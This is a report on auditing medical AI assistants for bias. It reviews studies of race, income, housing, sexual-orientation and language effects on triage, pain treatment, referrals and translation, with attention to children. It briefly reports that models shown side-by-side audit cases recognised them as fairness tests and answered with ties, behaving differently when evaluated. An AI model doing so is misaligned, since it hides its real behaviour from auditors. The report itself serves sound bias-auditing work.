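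A test that varies only patients' names, even several of them, covers one kind of demographic cue, and other cues can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identity in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. It measured how each cue changed a model's answers from one question to the next. When the cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were nearly identical (an average correlation of 0.98). Changes for the same group under different cues were much less alike (0.66), so how the prompt signaled identity mattered more than which group it signaled. In some tests, the apparent bias reversed direction when the cue changed.

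It seems sensible to use at least two kinds of cue that the assistant will receive in practice, and to report the results for each kind separately. An assistant that reads parents' messages will receive names and writing styles, while one linked to the medical record may also receive fields for race and insurance.

Each version of a patient case should go into a separate conversation, because a tie between identical cases shown side by side reveals very little about how a model treats patients who arrive one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed five models side-by-side job applications, loan files or emergency cases that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models ranked them equally every time, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave ties when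 the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood.

### Seeds, false alarms and missed differences

An auditor can run both versions of a case with the same random seed so that fewer answers differ by chance. Where this works, a smaller audit can detect the same difference. But some services don't accept a seed, and Young and Matthews found no benefit in 11 of the 22 setups they could check, including all those with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

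Matched seeds can also make the noise floor misleading, so the floor and the change rate have to come from the same kind of pairs. Gemma 3's decisions about strong opioids differed between patients of different stated identities in 5.7% of same-seed pairs, far below its floor of 17.9%, which came from runs with different seeds. When the researchers also used different seeds for the two patients, 19.3% of the decisions differed.

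Testing many attributes produces false alarms. Even if a model treats everyone alike, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The Holm correction keeps that chance below 5% by setting stricter thresholds for the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported.

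The Holm correction suits a few comparisons that will decide whether the hospital adopts the product. The looser method is better for a broad search, where staff can retest anything suspicious on new cases. Both increase the chance of missing a real difference, so it helps to choose the main comparisons before the audit starts.

An audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting known disparities in their triage data. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimate for a planted difference of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their audit could therefore rule out large effects of this kind but not small ones.

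The hospital can also show that a difference is small by deciding in advance on the largest difference that would not matter clinically, then checking whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Young and Matthews could show that all differences in pain ratings were under one point out of ten, which is evidence of similar treatment. Their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it remains unclear whether those decisions were similar across groups.

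### Comparing error rates in real conversations

A counterfactual audit cannot detect problems in the cases themselves, such as less complete medical records for one group. To find such problems, clinicians have to grade a random sample of real conversations from each group, with the group hidden from them as far as the text allows.

The main obstacle is the number of conversations. Suppose severe errors occur in 2% of conversations for one group and 1% for another. A common formula for the number needed per group is

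n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 is for the 5% significance level and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning a study of the calculated size would detect the difference four times out of five. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations per group. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to these calculations, gives a slightly different formula with almost the same result.

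Grading 4,600 conversations at five minutes each would take a clinician more than 380 hours. Larger differences are much easier to detect, so about 430 conversations per group would be enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one. A hospital might therefore compare all clinically important errors first, though groups that differ on those may not differ on severe errors.

Small groups are the hardest to assess. If a group accounts for 5% of users, a simple random sample would need about 46,000 conversations to include 2,300 from that group, so the hospital should sample it more heavily. Adding conversations from the larger group has limited benefit. Even if the hospital knew that the larger group's rate was exactly 1%, it would still need about 1,500 conversations from a smaller group with a 2% rate to detect the difference.

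*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a way to estimate performance in groups with fewer than 25 observations by using the structure of the data across groups. This could be useful for common errors. But if severe errors occur in 2% of conversations, 25 conversations contain an average of 0.5 severe errors, so the estimate would depend mostly on the method's assumptions.

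Comparing how often an assistant misses emergencies in each group takes even larger samples, because only real emergencies count. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make this point about clinical risk scores, and it applies equally to triage by an assistant. Telling a 20% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 200 emergencies per group. If one conversation in 50 is an emergency, that means about 10,000 conversations per group. Few hospitals could collect that many soon after adopting a product, so a set of invented emergencies is probably the better first test.

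### Different patients ask different questions

Even a reliable difference in error rates between groups may arise only because one group asks more complex questions. For example, an assistant might make severe errors on 1% of simple questions and 5% of complex ones, regardless of who asks. If 10% of one group's questions and 40% of another's are complex, the groups' overall rates of severe error are 1.4% and 2.6%.

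For this reason, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness. They suggest comparing similar cases or weighting the results as if both groups had the same mix of cases. That would help the hospital find the cause, but families in the second group would still encounter almost twice as many severe errors. The hospital might have to stop the assistant from answering complex questions.

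Adjustment can also hide unfairness. If a clinic keeps shorter notes on patients who need an interpreter, and this is one reason the assistant serves them badly, comparing only patients with equally short notes would hide that effect. Deciding what to adjust for therefore requires a view of how the difference arose, which the data alone cannot show.

The hospital's choice of which conversations to check can also distort the result. A hospital that learns of errors only when families complain or return will miss errors among families who do neither. Its results will also be misleading if it counts past treatment as the right answer. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used program that estimated patients' needs from their past healthcare costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the program gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients.

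### When a difference is justified

Disease rates differ between groups, but a patient's identity is rarely a good guide to their individual risk. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black children in the United States than among White children, yet the great majority of Black children do not have it and some children of other backgrounds do. Newborn screening tests for the disease directly, so an assistant should ask for the result if it doesn't have it, and has no reason to use race once it does.

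Pfohl and colleagues express the same idea statistically. Group membership adds no information if the clinical facts capture everything relevant to the outcome. If important facts are missing, membership may improve predictions on average because it acts as a proxy for them. For an individual child, it is usually safer to obtain the missing fact.

Some details that look social are clinically relevant. Aljohani and colleagues treat it as potential bias when a model's output changes after a mention of race, language, insurance, income or housing. They analyze recent hospitalization, arrival by ambulance and concerns about safety at home separately. For example, a toddler with a bruise may need to be seen sooner if there is reason to think the home is unsafe.

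The hospital should write down which differences are acceptable before it sees the results, because it is easy to invent a justification afterward. Bellibatlu and colleagues do this for each combination of patient attribute and decision, and they specify which direction of difference is acceptable. For patients with limited English, they accept earlier follow-up and more referrals, but not the reverse. They accept no difference by insurance in decisions about urgency or pain relief. The researchers set these rules themselves, so a hospital would want its own clinicians to review them.

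Giving identical answers to different patient groups can also be wrong. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it can read too high in people with dark skin. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which dangerously low oxygen despite an apparently acceptable reading was three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. An assistant that reassured every parent whose child had a reading of 93% would pass a counterfactual audit on race, but it would probably miss the need for oxygen more often in children with dark skin.

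The audit would also miss an assistant that undertreated every child's pain equally. To catch that, clinicians have to compare the answers with a standard of good care. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that published standards come from the same health system whose unequal treatment the audit is meant to detect.

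## What tests for race, sex and income bias have found

Audits of LLMs for demographic bias seem to have reached opposite conclusions. In 2025, a team at Mount Sinai in New York reported that nine models changed their advice on otherwise identical emergency cases depending on the patient's stated race, income, housing or sexual orientation. In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported that 17 models showed no reliable difference by race or sex in how they assessed pain or recommended treating it.

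The two results conflict less than they seem to. The largest differences in the Mount Sinai study were in referrals for mental health assessment, for patients given labels such as "homeless" or "transgender", which the pain study did not test. Race alone had a small effect in both studies, usually slightly more care for Black patients. There is much less evidence on children.

### Emergency and bowel-disease cases in adults

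Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. Half of the cases were real and half invented, according to Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals*. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

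Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. This held in comparison with both unlabeled versions of the same cases and physicians' judgments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was clinically warranted. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, while often recommending basic tests or no tests for low- and middle-income patients. These differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

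An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reports the size of the differences for each decision. It used 500 invented cases and 23 labels. The table gives the average gap between labeled patients and the same patients without a label, as a percentage of each question's scale. Each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected.

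| Decision | Average gap |
|---|---|
| How urgent the case is | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| Which further tests to run | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Where to treat the patient | 1.0% to 2.4% |
| Whether to assess mental health | 2.2% to 25.0% |

For three of the four decisions, the average gap was small in every model. Some labels had larger effects. For example, Qwen2-72B recommended more testing for high-income patients, equivalent to moving about one in five of them up a step on a four-step scale from no tests to advanced imaging. But the label "Black" raised the share of cases rated urgent by less than two percentage points across the nine models.

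The differences in mental health recommendations are harder to dismiss. One case described a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as bisexual, gay or transgender, but not when the case had no label. Two physicians saw no clinical reason for one. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain 40 cases in which its recommendation changed in this way, and in 30 it explicitly used the patient's group to justify the recommendation. It often wrote that such patients are more vulnerable to mental illness, which may be true on average but has little to do with a strained back.

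The label "heterosexual" had the same effect in the back-pain case and in three of the four other examples that Omar and colleagues describe. So part of the effect probably comes from mentioning sexual orientation at all, which doctors rarely do in a note about back pain. But that can't explain all of it, because across all cases LGBTQIA+ patients still got this recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual patients.

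Suggesting an unnecessary mental health assessment could be harmful. Another example was a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and severe chest pain radiating to the back, which can be signs of a tear in the aorta. For this patient, the suggestion is at best a distraction, and at worst it could lead a clinician to take the pain less seriously.

The same pattern appears in clinic patients with bowel symptoms, many of whom have long-term conditions. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases with 33 sociodemographic labels. The models were more likely to refer patients for mental health care if the label described them as homeless, unemployed, low-income or, for some groups, transgender. The odds ratio was 1.63 for Black homeless patients and 1.49 for low-income patients. If a model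 referred 20% of unlabeled patients, it would refer about 29% and 27% of these groups at those ratios.

Psychological treatment helps some people with irritable bowel syndrome, so a referral can be appropriate. But when two patients have identical symptoms, unemployment is a poor reason to refer only one of them. A patient whose pain is attributed to stress may also wait longer for a test that would detect inflammation.

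This confirmation is only partly independent, because three of the five researchers also worked on the Mount Sinai study and the two designs are very similar. An LLM wrote all 100 cases, although two gastroenterologists checked them.

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), a group in China and Australia, tested three Chinese models on 19 teaching cases. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, using two options for each in every combination, and ran each version 25 times to reduce the risk of mistaking random variation for bias. Changing these details significantly altered where the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Sex made a difference in eight cases, ethnicity in seven and income in five.

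These changes did not consistently favor any group, except that the models tended to rank the diagnosis higher for insured patients. The treatment advice did consistently favor some groups. The models more often suggested sending patients to another hospital if they were poor, uninsured or from an ethnic minority, and they were more likely to recommend pain medication for men. The difference in pain medication is the clearest sign of worse treatment for women among the findings described here, but the models tested were already dated when the study appeared in July 2025.

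### Triage of children

Aljohani and colleagues audited children's triage using records of 352 real emergency department visits. They told ten open models to ignore details such as race, insurance and housing, then added one such detail at a time. They dropped one model from the analysis because its answers matched across five identical runs in fewer than 4% of cases.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, changed the urgency level it assigned in 16.0% of comparisons, moving children to a less urgent level in 11.5% and to a more urgent one in 4.5%. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, the rate fell to 5.3% (3.9% less urgent and 1.3% more urgent). Fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the changes, but roughly three in four of those that remained were still to a less urgent level, the more dangerous direction.

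These totals include phrases that describe well-off families as well as poor ones, so they can't show which children would wait longer. The results for individual phrases can, so the table lists how often the original model moved a child after each phrase.

| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% |
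| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| High-income neighborhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Commercially insured | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past admission | 1.7% | 14.2% |

The model treated Black and White children almost alike. The shares it moved to a less urgent level differed by 1.7 percentage points, or six children out of 352. Housing had a far larger effect. The model moved 64 children to a less urgent level when the phrase described stable housing, compared with 9 when it described homelessness.

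The model rated children as more urgent when they were poor, uninsured, homeless or in need of an interpreter, and as less urgent when their circumstances were comfortable. Extra caution about a homeless child might be defensible, since the family may struggle to come back if the child gets worse. Lowering a child's urgency because the parents have a stable home is much harder to defend. The model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so random variation can't explain the pattern.

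The fine-tuned model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Adding a phrase about a low-deprivation neighborhood led it to rate 5.1% of children as less urgent, compared with 1.1% for a high-deprivation neighborhood. The largest change came from describing a busy night or weekend, which led the model to rate 10.5% of children as less urgent, even though crowding does not make a child less ill.

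Fine-tuning may also have taught the model biases that this kind of audit can't detect. The training examples used urgency levels assigned by nurses, and Aljohani and colleagues cite research showing that the levels nurses assign differ by patients' race, language and insurance. If the nurses under-triaged some children whose records also differed in ways other than stated race, the model could have learned to under-triage similar records while ignoring the word "Black".

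Medical training and a larger size did not reliably help. Adding a phrase about race or language moved the answer of MedGemma-27B-Text, a model built for medicine, by more than one level in 55% of comparisons. With changes this frequent, any extra line of text would probably have disrupted its answers. The results are a good reason not to use the model for triage in this form, but weak evidence about how it treats any particular group.

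### Questions about obesity and maturity

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked the public web versions of seven more recent assistants, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, about childhood obesity. Each question described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or household income. The assistants rated the low-income child at higher risk in 40 of 42 decisions. Most also rated Black and Hispanic children at higher risk than White children on most topics.

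The basic question described both children as healthy, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked "Which child has a higher risk of developing obesity". It gave no height, weight or eating habits, so the children differed only by group. Wang and colleagues note that obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States and that low income is one of the most consistent risk factors, so an assistant that names the low-income child is repeating a correct population statistic.

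When asked whether an urban or a rural child was at higher risk, the American models tended to choose the rural child and the Chinese models the urban child. Which child is at higher risk varies between countries, so the models may have reproduced the most common statistics in their training text.

The answers are still flawed. If diet, exercise, sleep and family history are the same, much of the reason for the higher risk is gone, and "about equal" or "I can't tell from this" would be a better reply. Telling a parent that a child is at risk because of race is also not useful when a scale and a growth chart would answer the question. But the study does not show that an assistant would advise a Black child and a White child differently if their measurements were the same.

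In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, a study from outside medicine, Castleman and Korolova (2025) tested models for a known human bias, the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexually experienced and more to blame than White girls of the same age. They asked models to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature", "defiant" and "intimate". Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls an average of 4.83 and White girls 3.10. GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than White girls on these traits, while every other model rated them higher.

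The average gap of 0.62 points overstates the specific bias, because the models also rated Black girls 0.43 points higher on "sweet", "kind" and "gentle". In a more realistic test, the models invented profiles of two girls and then decided, for example, which one deserved the harsher punishment at school. They chose the Black girl more often. In a related test, two of four image generators drew Black girls who looked older than the White girls.

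None of this involved a patient, but it is relevant because a clinician's assumptions about a girl's maturity affect her care. Castleman and Korolova cite research linking this bias in people to unnecessary tests for sexually transmitted infections. An assistant with the same bias might assume that a 13-year-old with abdominal pain is sexually active if she is Black and overlook the possibility if she is White, and either mistake could harm her.

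### Evidence against bias

The larger of Young and Matthews' two studies provides the strongest evidence that current models do not discriminate by race or sex. They ran 17 models, some with several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset for detecting bias in pain treatment. Each case appeared with every combination of four races and two sexes, either stated directly or suggested by a name. The researchers compared the results for each group with those for White men.

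None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. The pain ratings were especially close. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the results ruled out any difference larger than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and a difference that small would not matter to a patient.

The results on opioids, the strongest painkillers, are less precise. In 229 of 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases, the study could rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. By comparison, Young and Matthews cite an emergency department where 45% of women and 56% of men with similar abdominal pain received one, so the study would probably have found a gap that large in most of the models. The smaller study, which used only the six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

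Six differences remained after a correction applied within each model separately, and all six favored Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men. The other five differences were mostly in pain ratings and were less than a fifth of a point.

Differences between models were much larger. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's pain treatment far more than the patient's race would.

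In nine of the 17 setups tested on the Q-Pain cases, the model offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so it could offer one only slightly more often to any other group. The expert answer in all 50 cases was to offer the opioid at the low dose, so the study can't show whether models are equally good at withholding opioids from patients who should not have them. Young and Matthews did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. Their own six patients were all adults, aged 24 to 45.

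An audit like this can miss bias if its cases include the patient's own pain rating. In a pilot experiment, two of the four models repeated that rating every time, and the others did so in most answers. A test using those cases would have shown equal treatment only because the models were copying the number.

Two other tests had similar results. Young and Matthews describe an earlier study by an unrelated group, in which GPT-4 and Gemini gave the same pain ratings and opioid recommendations for 40 real cases regardless of the patient's race or sex. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health and found that race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect on triage. Girish Nadkarni was a senior researcher on both that test and the Mount Sinai study, so the difference between their results is unlikely to be due to one laboratory's tendency to find bias.

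The ChatGPT Health result is weak evidence about bias in emergencies. With only 32 clear emergencies for each of two groups, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 35 percentage points or more in how often the model missed them. The result makes extreme discrimination unlikely but does not rule out a smaller difference that would matter to patients.

### Older and newer models

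Older models showed racial bias. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, GPT-3.5 wrote reports about 200 patients. It distorted the patient's history in 16 of them and gave substantially different diagnoses by race in 21. In one example, it added a safari trip in South Africa to the histories of Black men. The original Q-Pain tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found differences in treatment by race and gender. Newer models have since passed a test that used the same cases but different prompts. Improvement in the models is a plausible reason for much of the change.

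The gap between the Mount Sinai study and the pain study seems more likely to come from the two teams asking about different things than from improvement in the models. Omar and colleagues collected their first Mount Sinai results in September 2024 from models that included Llama 3.1 70B. In the pain study, Young and Matthews tested its close successor, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that it rated pain almost identically across groups.

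Both Aljohani and colleagues and Young and Matthews tested gpt-oss-120b, so their results can be compared more directly. In the triage audit, adding a phrase about race or language changed 53% of the model's answers. In the pain study, its average rating for each group was within 0.2 points of its rating for White men. The two results are compatible because the model's shifts in triage largely cancelled out. Its answers change easily when text is added, but they show little overall tendency to favor any group.

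That is still a safety problem, but it calls for a more stable model, which is a different remedy from correcting a prejudice.

Wang and colleagues cite review evidence that gender bias appeared in 93.7% of studies of medical LLMs and racial or ethnic bias in 90.9%. These are shares of studies, so we can't tell from them how large the bias is or whether current models still have it.

### Different questions and different cues

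In the Mount Sinai results, the average gap depended heavily on which decision the models were asked to make. With the same models, cases and labels, it was at most 2.4% for three decisions and as high as 25% for the fourth. If the researchers had asked only about urgency, they would have found very little difference.

A likely reason is that clinical facts largely settle some decisions. A heart rate, a fever or a broken leg limits how much a model's urgency rating can vary. In the pain study, differences between cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's ratings. When a patient has a strained back, the clinical details don't determine whether they need a mental health assessment, so a demographic label has more influence. This suggests that auditors should concentrate on decisions that leave room for judgment, such as referrals, follow-up and how much to reassure a worried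 parent.

How researchers signal identity also makes some difference. When Young and Matthews stated a patient's race, 15 of 17 setups rated Black patients' pain slightly higher on average than White patients' pain, compared with 12 when they used names. This fits their untested suggestion that models respond more carefully to stated labels. It could also help explain why the Mount Sinai team, which used such labels, found slightly more urgent care for Black patients. The two studies' findings on race differ less than their views on whether those findings show bias.

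### Noise and sample size

Random variation can't explain the largest differences in the Mount Sinai study. The 2024 version did not control for variability in the models' responses, so a change in any single answer may be random. But random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out over 500 cases, so they would not repeatedly produce more mental health referrals for the same groups.

Noise matters more when differences are small. Nine models answering 500 cases give 4,500 answers for each label and question, enough for a difference of less than two percentage points to be statistically significant. In the pain study, each comparison on the clinician-written cases used 150 pairs of answers from one model, too few to detect an effect that small on opioid decisions. Finding no significant difference there is consistent with the small racial differences that Omar and colleagues reported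 for urgency.

Young and Matthews also measured how often an answer changed when they ran the same prompt again. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often, by a median of half a percentage point. The Mount Sinai results would be easier to interpret with a similar baseline for each decision.

### Circumstances compared with race

In several of these studies, a patient's circumstances affected the advice more than race did. According to Down To Earth, the models in the Mount Sinai study recommended a mental health assessment for 74% of patients labeled only as homeless, 77% of those labeled White and homeless, and 80% of those labeled Black and homeless. Levartovsky and colleagues also found more referrals for homeless patients of every race.

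Young and Matthews describe a similar result from an emergency triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, who checked the models' priorities against what later happened to patients. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

This pattern probably explains more of the disagreement than the models' age does. The pain study varied only race and sex, the attributes developers have the most reason to check before release. Its 17 models might behave like the Mount Sinai ones if asked whether a homeless patient with back pain needed a mental health assessment.

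A patient's circumstances can justify some difference in clinical recommendations, so an auditor has to decide how large a difference is reasonable. The Mount Sinai team used physicians' judgments as its standard and concluded that the differences it found were larger than clinical reasoning supported.

The evidence suggests that a recent model is fairly unlikely to recommend openly worse pain treatment for an adult described as Black or female. It gives much less assurance about patients whose records mention homelessness, addiction or a psychiatric diagnosis. People with long-term illness are especially exposed to this risk because a record that covers many years is more likely to include such details.

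### What remains untested in children

The pediatric studies by Aljohani and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues did not ask whether a child needed a mental health assessment, the decision that produced the largest differences in adults. The question matters for teenagers with headaches or stomach pain, whose symptoms clinicians may attribute to stress. Both studies also left out sexual orientation and gender identity, which had some of the strongest effects in adults.

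Pain treatment is another gap in the evidence. A toddler can't rate their own pain, so an assistant has only a caregiver's description of crying, sleep and movement. The family's identity can then more easily influence the answer, and results from adults who can describe their own pain may not apply to toddlers.

Auditing for bias is harder when a parent writes on a child's behalf, because the message may reveal the parent's education, job or immigration status, none of which describes the child. Aljohani and colleagues added one detail at a time, as a labeled line, to well-documented hospital records. Real families have several of these characteristics at once and mention them in passing. A model might respond little to "uninsured" or "no regular doctor" alone and more strongly to a message that includes both.

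The audit's data also left out most children at the highest level of urgency and those who came mainly for behavioral problems. It therefore can't show whether a model would miss more life-threatening emergencies in one group than in another. The audit covered only open models, so it is uncertain whether the commercial assistants that parents use would respond to the same details.

Long-term treatment may be the largest gap in this testing. Wang and colleagues asked about the risk of obesity, not about care for a child who already has it, and the triage audit covered single visits. Neither tested whether an assistant would suggest stronger asthma medication, an insulin pump or an earlier specialist appointment equally often for children with the same needs. These decisions recur throughout childhood, so a difference too small to notice in any one answer could still leave some children with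 worse-controlled disease.

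## Whether language, wording and reading level change the quality of answers

Families also differ in the language they use, how they phrase a question and how well they read. Any of these can lead to a worse answer even when the message contains nothing about race or income.

### The same question in several languages

The strongest commercial models now answer medical questions nearly as well in other languages as in English, but many open models do much worse. For *HealMed* (2026), 23 physicians and other medical experts corrected machine translations of 1,000 English test items into eight languages. On the items with fixed answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

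For the five commercial models, average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below the average for the other six languages. The gap was 13.6 to 20.8 points for the three models built for medicine, so a product's medical label does not guarantee that it works well in these three languages.

Ten of the models also wrote free-text answers. An LLM judge scored 10% of the English answers and 60% of the Zulu answers below 3 out of 5, and nearly a third of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language. Eight of the ten were open or medical models, so these averages poorly reflect the performance of GPT-5.4, which scored as well in the three less-resourced languages as in the others.

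The weaker models still matter because clinics without reliable internet may have to run a small model on their own computers. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote 12 questions about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease (a lifelong inherited illness) in English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two Hausa speakers graded each answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful).

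The average score of five small models fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. About 5% of their English answers were harmful, compared with 25% or 38% of their Hausa answers, depending on how the graders treated unintelligible and evasive replies. One model answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

A large commercial model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem is small models, not the language. They are probably right, given the *HealMed* results, but their own evidence is weak. The five small models gave 120 of the 128 answers and the large model gave only eight. The averages for each disease suggest that all eight were about tuberculosis. The study therefore doesn't show that the large model would recognize the emergency in the malaria question, which describes a child who is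 unable to drink.

Differences in accuracy between widely used languages are small and do not always favor English. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, put 150 yes-or-no questions to 11 chatbots in May 2025, and the chatbots answered 95.3% correctly in English and 93.8% in Chinese. In *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, a study of dental emergencies, ChatGPT-5.2 was more accurate in Chinese (95.3%) than in English (92.1%), while DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in English (94.8%) than in Chinese or Arabic (90.8% each).

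The most relevant comparison for long-term illness concerns diabetes during Ramadan, when many Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. Someone who takes insulin as usual but doesn't eat can develop dangerously low blood sugar, so the dose or its timing may have to change. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on 23 cases in English and Arabic, and repeated every question two weeks later.

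Nineteen of the 138 Arabic answers (13.8%) were harmful or contradicted the guideline, compared with 11 of the 138 English answers (8.0%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a study would need about 450 answers per language to detect a gap of this size reliably. Gemini gave eight such answers in Arabic and two in English, while ChatGPT gave five in Arabic and seven in English. Accuracy scores matched in only 67% of the repeated pairs, so some of these differences are probably noise.

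There is less evidence on children. *Evaluating Accuracy, Reliability, and Interpretability of Large Language Model Responses* (Haver, Yi and colleagues) compared English and Spanish answers about childhood constipation, but used only four questions. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, including some about physical and mental health. Answers in Urdu scored lower than those in English, Mandarin or Hindi, and several small models did especially badly in Urdu.

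Websites can also be worse in a less widely used language. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* reports that Romanian websites covered autism less completely than English ones. When the researchers asked chatbots about each topic separately, the answers were more accurate than the websites, particularly in Romanian.

### Translated discharge instructions

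Hospitals can also use software to translate what a clinician has written. The best pediatric evidence comes from a 2025 study by Martos, Fields and colleagues. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* divided 34 real sets of discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Professional translators graded a machine translation and a professional translation of each section without knowing which was which.

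The software was a neural machine translation program, built only for translation, rather than an LLM. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred it because they feared an LLM would hallucinate. The table shows how often a translation contained an error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
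|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Examples of the most serious grade include an asthma plan that omitted the instruction to take rescue and controller medicines when the child feels unwell. In another example, parents were told to check the position of a "test tube" before each feed, but the original said a nasogastric tube (one that runs through the nose to the stomach).

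The Somali machine translations were so poor that a family might be safer without them. In Spanish, machine and professional translation did equally well when compared section by section. The difference in the number of whole sets of instructions with an important error (eight against four) could be due to chance, but 34 sets are too few to show that the methods are equally safe. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions also had important errors.

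The accuracy of LLM translations also depends on the target language. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations of 100 instructions accurate. The review *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 translated more than 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but about 89% into Russian. Up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

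*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate translated four instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Translators found potentially harmful errors in the Copilot and Google Translate versions but none in ChatGPT-4's. Because ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, its true rate of harmful translations could still be as high as 26%. The paper also cites two pediatric studies. In one, ChatGPT translated standardized instructions into Portuguese about as well as professionals did. In the other, it made an unacceptable number of errors when translating instructions for boys' surgery into Vietnamese.

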